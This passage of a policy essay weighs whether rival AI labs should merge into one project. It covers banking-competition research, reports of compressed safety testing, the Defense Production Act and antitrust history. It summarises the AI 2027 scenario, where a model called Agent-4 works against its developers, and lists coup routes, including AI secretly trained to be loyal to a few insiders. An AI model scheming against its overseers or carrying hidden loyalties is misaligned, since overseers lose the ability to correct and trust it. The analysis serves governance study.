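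John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò reached the opposite conclusion in a theoretical paper in 2005. Banks with little competition charge higher interest on loans, which leads borrowers to take bigger gambles and default more often. In 2010 David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo pointed out that higher interest also gives banks more income from the borrowers who do repay. In their model, adding banks to a very concentrated market can make failures less likely at first, but adding still more makes them more likely.

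Studies have not settled whether competition makes banks less stable. Thorsten Beck, Olivier De Jonghe and Glenn Schepens found in 2013 that the relationship varies widely between countries, and that competition does more damage where deposit insurance is generous. Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek combined 598 estimates from 31 studies in 2016 and found almost no effect on average.

Keeley's argument carries over to AI fairly well, since a lab with a secure and profitable position has more to lose from a disaster. The mechanism that Boyd and De Nicolò describe does not, because a lab's customers do not become riskier when prices rise. But a large merged lab might take more risks if it believed the government would have to rescue it. The banking studies are mainly a reason not to trust a theory just because it is convincing. The AI models have had no comparable test, and most of them assume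 that going faster means being less safe.

### Whether competition has shortened safety testing

The best direct evidence concerns OpenAI. Outside testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities had been discovered only after two months.

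OpenAI said it had not cut corners on GPT-4o and that automated tests had made its process more efficient. Automation is a reasonable partial explanation for shorter testing. Labs also release models more often than in 2023, so each one differs less from the last and may need less testing. But automation doesn't explain why a launch date would determine how long the tests last.

The labs refer to competitors more openly in their own policies. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Many outside experts expect this kind of behaviour. One of the 272 who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought market pressure would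 lead companies to release models even when they knew serious harm was likely.

But competition evidently does not stop a lab from holding back for a while when it sees a specific danger. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the security flaws it could find, and OpenAI paused training twice later that year while its rivals carried on.

None of this shows what labs would do with fewer competitors. Inflection stopped building frontier models in March 2024, and the reports of OpenAI's shortest tests are all about models released after that. But Inflection was such a weak competitor that its departure probably made no difference to OpenAI.

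## The merged American project in AI 2027

No government has yet forced rival AI labs to merge, and the most detailed account of how it might happen is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) describes, month by month, the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It has two endings. In one, the leading American lab keeps racing, and its AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, called the slowdown ending, a safety emergency leads the president to merge the American labs within weeks, and humans stay in control.

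### How the labs combine

The leading lab in the story is OpenBrain, a fictional company. Its American competitors are three to nine months behind, and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese lab, is two months behind. In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4, the model that does most of their research, is working against them. A whistleblower tells the press, and the government amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. In October the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

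Much of the safety gain comes before the merger. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, brings in several dozen outside experts, catches the copies contradicting one another, and shuts the model down. It then trains Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. But Safer-1 makes AI research only 20 times as fast, down from 70 times with Agent-4, so DeepCent catches up.

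The president arranges the merger in November to protect OpenBrain's lead. He uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing capacity to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%, which is about five times DeepCent's share.

The merger in AI 2027 is closer to a forced licence-and-hire deal than to a full merger, because OpenBrain takes the other companies' computers and much of their staff but not the companies. The deal also depends on those companies' leaders filing no lawsuits and accepting token payments, which AI 2027 assumes they do in return for a role in the new project. A real president would have more trouble. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who could sue directors for giving away valuable contracts. Outsiders also can't tell which American lab is ahead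 in late 2026, so the president would have to choose which one gets the others' computers and staff without knowing which is ahead.

Buying computers from labs that are well behind does little to ease a race, as the formal models suggest. It helps OpenBrain only because DeepCent is so close, and OpenBrain uses little of the regained lead for safety. In February 2028 the president rejects a deal with China that would have allowed more time. OpenBrain has superintelligence by April, six months after the vote to slow down. Some researchers beg for more time, but the company continues because DeepCent is right behind it.

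### Who controls the merged project

The new Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. The whole committee must approve changes to the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. Members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for any of them to plot with its help.

These rules do more to protect committee members from one another than to protect the public from the committee. In May 2028 the committee's project releases a superhuman model instructed to improve public opinion of AI, and nobody tells the public about the instructions. When an opposition candidate calls for Congress to take control, the vice president answers that Congress would be too slow.

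The committee keeps the 2028 election mostly fair, but Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee would eventually have to give up its power or use it to end democracy, and they consider both outcomes plausible. They describe the slowdown ending as a forecast, not a recommendation, and say it makes optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers could align AI with human intentions.

### What the forecasters recommend now

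In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan that it does recommend. In this scenario superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, about two years later than in the slowdown ending, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, force labs to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

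*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, lists four principles:

- Ban rapid bursts of progress in which AI automates AI research.
- Publish the training methods and safety techniques used at frontier data centres.
- Let several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, so that no project gets far ahead.
- Make progress reversible. If the deal collapses, each country can destroy computing capacity that the other has added since signing it.

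This plan is nearly the opposite of the merger in *AI 2027*. Several labs with similar capabilities would normally race harder, so the plan depends on an enforceable limit on all of them.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has almost no procedures for deciding which uses of computing the governments may permit or forbid. The two governments could then become the small group with too much power. A reply, apparently from one of the planners, argues that the plan at least puts frontier AI in more hands and lets the public see more of what is happening. This seems a fair defence of the plan's direction, but it doesn't supply the missing procedures.

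### What the Defense Production Act can do

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950. Its most famous power lets the president require a company to accept a contract needed for national defence and fill it before other orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so it could plausibly cover a model that attacks computer networks.

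*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that these powers might be enough to put all American AGI development in one government project. They probably are enough to move computing capacity. Much of the labs' capacity belongs to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the president could order those companies to serve one project first. It is much less clear that the president could do the rest of what happens in the story:

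- The act says nothing about transferring a company's shares. It originally let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953.
- It cannot make researchers work for a different employer.
- An order to stop research altogether would be a strange use of a law about supplying the military. Taking nearly all of a lab's computers might have the same effect, but a court could see this as a seizure that requires full compensation.

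The government can also use the act to weaken AI safeguards. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic unless the company allowed unrestricted military use of Claude, according to the newsletter ExoBrain (2026). Dario Amodei refused to remove safeguards against mass surveillance of civilians and fully autonomous weapons. Under the government's rules, a company may decline an order for something it does not supply, so Anthropic could have argued that it does not sell a version of Claude without these safeguards. A single national project would find it much harder to refuse.

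The government could also gain a say in several labs without merging them, by taking a stake in each. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* mentioned reports in June 2026 that senior officials had discussed taking shares in major AI companies, and that Sam Altman had raised the idea of OpenAI giving some up voluntarily.

### Voluntary agreements between rivals

Section 708 of the act is more useful to labs that want to cooperate while staying separate. It lets competitors make a voluntary agreement under government supervision, with a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. The procedure has several steps:

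1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence.
2. A government official chairs the companies' meetings and keeps a full transcript.
3. The attorney general consults the FTC's chair and certifies that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
4. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

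The defence covers only actions within the agreement, and a company that relies on it must prove that it followed the rules. It also works against private plaintiffs, so it could have helped the labs against a lawsuit like *Buist*.

The United States has used such agreements to secure cargo ships and tankers for wartime. In August 2020, five months after declaring the pandemic a national emergency, it used one to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. These agreements were meant to increase supply, but a joint pause would reduce it, at least for a while. Its opponents would say that Congress never intended the agreements to be used that way. Sharing safety tests and warnings about attacks would fit the law better.

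The section is poorly suited to a full merger because its agreements are temporary and a merger is normally permanent. Five months is also too long to wait when a lab's model is already attacking other companies. To have this protection in an emergency, the labs and the government would need to prepare an agreement beforehand.

### How national security has affected antitrust cases

The government has often bent antitrust enforcement to suit national security without using a formal exemption. Cullen O'Keefe, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, examined twelve American cases. O'Keefe, in *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, reaches four conclusions:

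- National security has influenced antitrust enforcement many times over the past century.
- The government has rarely used antitrust law as a weapon for unrelated security goals. O'Keefe found only one such case, against the United Fruit Company in 1953, and it began for ordinary economic reasons.
- When security and economic considerations conflict, economics has gained weight over time.
- The president plays an important part in settling such conflicts.

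In 1943, Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, tried to prosecute railway companies for price-fixing. He also wanted to indict Union Pacific's chairman, Averell Harriman, who became ambassador to the Soviet Union that year. The administration stopped the case in the name of national defence, and Arnold resigned.

President Roosevelt suspended most antitrust cases in March 1942, after the War and Navy departments complained that the cases were disrupting production. The government postponed about 25 cases, but it also suspended the statute of limitations, and the Justice Department brought many cases after the war. AI labs that cooperated in an emergency with only an informal promise from the White House could likewise face prosecution afterward.

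In the other case, companies bargained for protection. Seven large oil companies had been dividing markets and fixing prices since the 1920s. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951 and Britain organised a boycott, the United States needed the companies to keep Europe supplied. President Truman let them coordinate under the Defense Production Act, although the Justice Department and the FTC objected.

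In June 1952 Truman ordered a criminal investigation of the same companies. He later reduced it to a civil case because the State Department wanted their help in settling the crisis in Iran. Under President Eisenhower, the companies refused to produce Iranian oil without antitrust immunity. The Justice Department agreed to grant it, even though its authority to do so outside the act was doubtful, and dropped its claims about production and refining. A government that depended on a merged AI lab for its defence would probably be just as reluctant to enforce the law against it.

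O'Keefe warns that twelve cases are few and that officials may have left no record of others. A recent merger also suggests that the trend towards economics may not last. The Justice Department sued in January 2025 to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper, a competitor in networking equipment, and settled that June. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2025) says the intelligence agencies had urged the department to support the deal as a counterweight to China's Huawei. PYMNTS reports that Gail Slater, who led the Antitrust Division at the time, later criticised that kind of argument, saying that national champions are too often "national chokepoints".

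### The case for one project

A single American project could use most of its lead over China for safety work, because it would have no American rival to stay ahead of. Pooling the labs' computers might also lengthen the lead. Speeding up early could therefore let the project slow down later, when its models were most dangerous.

Security is another advantage of merging, because a thief can otherwise steal a similar model from whichever lab has the weakest defences. One project would have fewer systems to protect and could get the government's best help. In *AI 2027*, China steals an OpenBrain model in February 2027. By the end of that year, both countries have much stronger defences, and neither can easily steal from the other.

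The merged project would also be easier to govern. China could negotiate with one American project instead of checking that every American lab was keeping a promise. The project's leaders could pause without a competitor's agreement or an antitrust exemption.

Another argument for merging is that fewer projects means fewer chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of building an AI that escapes control and causes a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of five projects does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The real difference would be smaller, because labs use similar methods and are likely to make the same mistakes. But if one uncontrolled AI is enough to cause a disaster, a single reckless lab could cause one even if the other four are careful.

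Some supporters of a national project recognize the danger of giving it too much power. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) presses for speed because Chinese labs are serious contenders, but it also calls for something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear weapons can't run a government or win an election.

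### The case against it

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, tentatively concludes that centralising development would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing labs have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct. They also have to sell their best models to keep up, which gives the rest of the world access. A single project would have no such rivals, and it would work more closely with a government led by one president.

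The worst outcome would be a coup. People who want to seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can refuse. An AI that could do those people's jobs might not refuse. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe several routes, which Forethought has also studied in its work on AI-enabled coups:

- A leader could control an army of AI-operated drones and robots that is stronger than the human one.
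- A president or chief executive could replace subordinates with AI that obeys orders without question.
- A few executives or security staff could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them. The AI could then pass this loyalty on to its successors.
- Whoever controlled the best AI could use its political advice and deny the same advice to opponents.

Secret loyalty and honest mistakes would both be harder to detect in a single project, because few outsiders would have the skill to find them. In *AI 2027*, the leaders of the other American labs distrust OpenBrain's safety record. After the merger they have seats on the committee, but no models or research teams of their own to check OpenBrain's claims. A flaw, a theft or a bad decision would also affect the whole American effort at once.

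A merger could provoke China as well. Forethought expects China would speed up, combine its own labs and try harder to steal American models. China might even blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. In AI 2027, China begins combining its labs in 2026, before the American merger. After the merger, it fears it can never catch up and considers going to war to force a slowdown. A longer lead could therefore give the leader more time for safety but also make an attack more likely.

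### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters of a merger can answer that good rules would limit the project's power. The rules could require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models, publish its risk assessments and stay out of politics. Forethought accepts that such rules would help, but points out that a company with competitors has to sell its products to survive, while a monopoly sells them only as long as someone forces it to. The project might ignore the rules once it was powerful enough.

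Forethought similarly argues for keeping several projects, since governments could regulate the race between them and require strong security at each. Both sides rely on competent government. A government that can't stop five labs from cutting corners would probably struggle to control one much stronger lab, but regulating five labs might also take longer than an emergency allows. A middle position would let several labs compete but require each to get a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. That would provide a single set of rules without a merger.

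Some supporters think a single project is inevitable, either because training will become too expensive for more than one lab or because the leader will use AI to pull far ahead. Forethought replies that a second project can pay for itself if total revenue is more than twice the cost of training. A government could also stop the leader from pulling away by making it sell older models to its competitors. One proposal is to apply this to models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for the leader's best model.

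The deepest disagreement is about whether misaligned AI or concentrated power is the greater danger. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which it acknowledges is lower than many other estimates. Someone who thinks 50% is closer has good reason to accept more concentrated power in return for a modest improvement in safety, since it hardly matters who is in charge of an AI that nobody can control. But that argument works only if the merger makes misalignment less likely, and with China close behind, as in *AI 2027*, the merged project may go nearly as fast as the separate labs did.

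### Designs that limit a merged lab's power

Several designs try to keep some of the benefits of a single project without creating an unchecked one:

| Design | Main benefit | What limits its power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint safety work | Shared tests, warnings and methods | The labs stay separate | They can keep racing |
| International project | One pace for all its members | Several governments share control | Slow to negotiate |
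| Dispersed control of a merged lab | Pooled computers and one set of rules | No small group can act alone | Insiders may change or ignore the rules |
| Merger with an end date | A temporary lead | The labs must separate again | Shared knowledge can't be taken back |

**Joint safety work** could begin soonest and would be the easiest to reverse. It would have helped in the first weeks of the *AI 2027* emergency, when OpenBrain needed outside experts more than computers. It would do little to stop a lab that saw the warning and carried on anyway.

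An international project would reassure the countries that joined, though not necessarily those outside. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours one and includes a draft treaty. One model is Intelsat, which the United States and ten other countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with about 61% of the votes and gave up its majority under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973. Like Intelsat, an AI project could start quickly under temporary terms. But if it built superintelligence before its members agreed on permanent terms, the country with the most votes would have little reason to give up any of those votes.

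Dispersed control could mean requiring several independent people to approve any use of the strongest models. The committee in *AI 2027* is a weak version, since the president is a member and some of the other officials are allies. A safer committee would include members chosen by the opposition party and the courts, and would give outside inspectors their own copies of the records. If every member had to agree to a change in the AI's rules, one person could block an urgent repair, so it would make sense to let any small group of members stop the system but require many more to expand its powers.

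Forethought also suggests dividing the work, with the central project doing only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests. The project would then have to share models nearly as capable as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would preserve outside expertise and give the public better access. But the project would still have access to the most capable models first, and it would be hard to check whether it followed a rule against using them for its own purposes.

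The American railways offer a precedent for a **merger with an end date**. President Wilson took control of them in December 1917, and one agency ran the competing lines as a single system. Congress guaranteed the owners an income and required government control to end within 21 months of a peace treaty. The government returned the railways in March 1920.

Railways were easier to separate than labs would be, because each company still owned its own track. After a year of working together, two labs' researchers would know each other's methods, and both labs would want the model they had built jointly. Giving each lab a copy would restart the race, so Congress would need to set limits on training before the labs separated.

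The people in charge would also have to give up their power on time. They could claim that the emergency had not ended, and a superintelligent adviser could help them make the case. A law could make it harder for them to stay in power by ending the merged lab's computing contracts on the chosen date unless Congress voted to renew them. Without that vote, the cloud companies would have to stop serving the lab, so its leaders could not extend their control by doing nothing.
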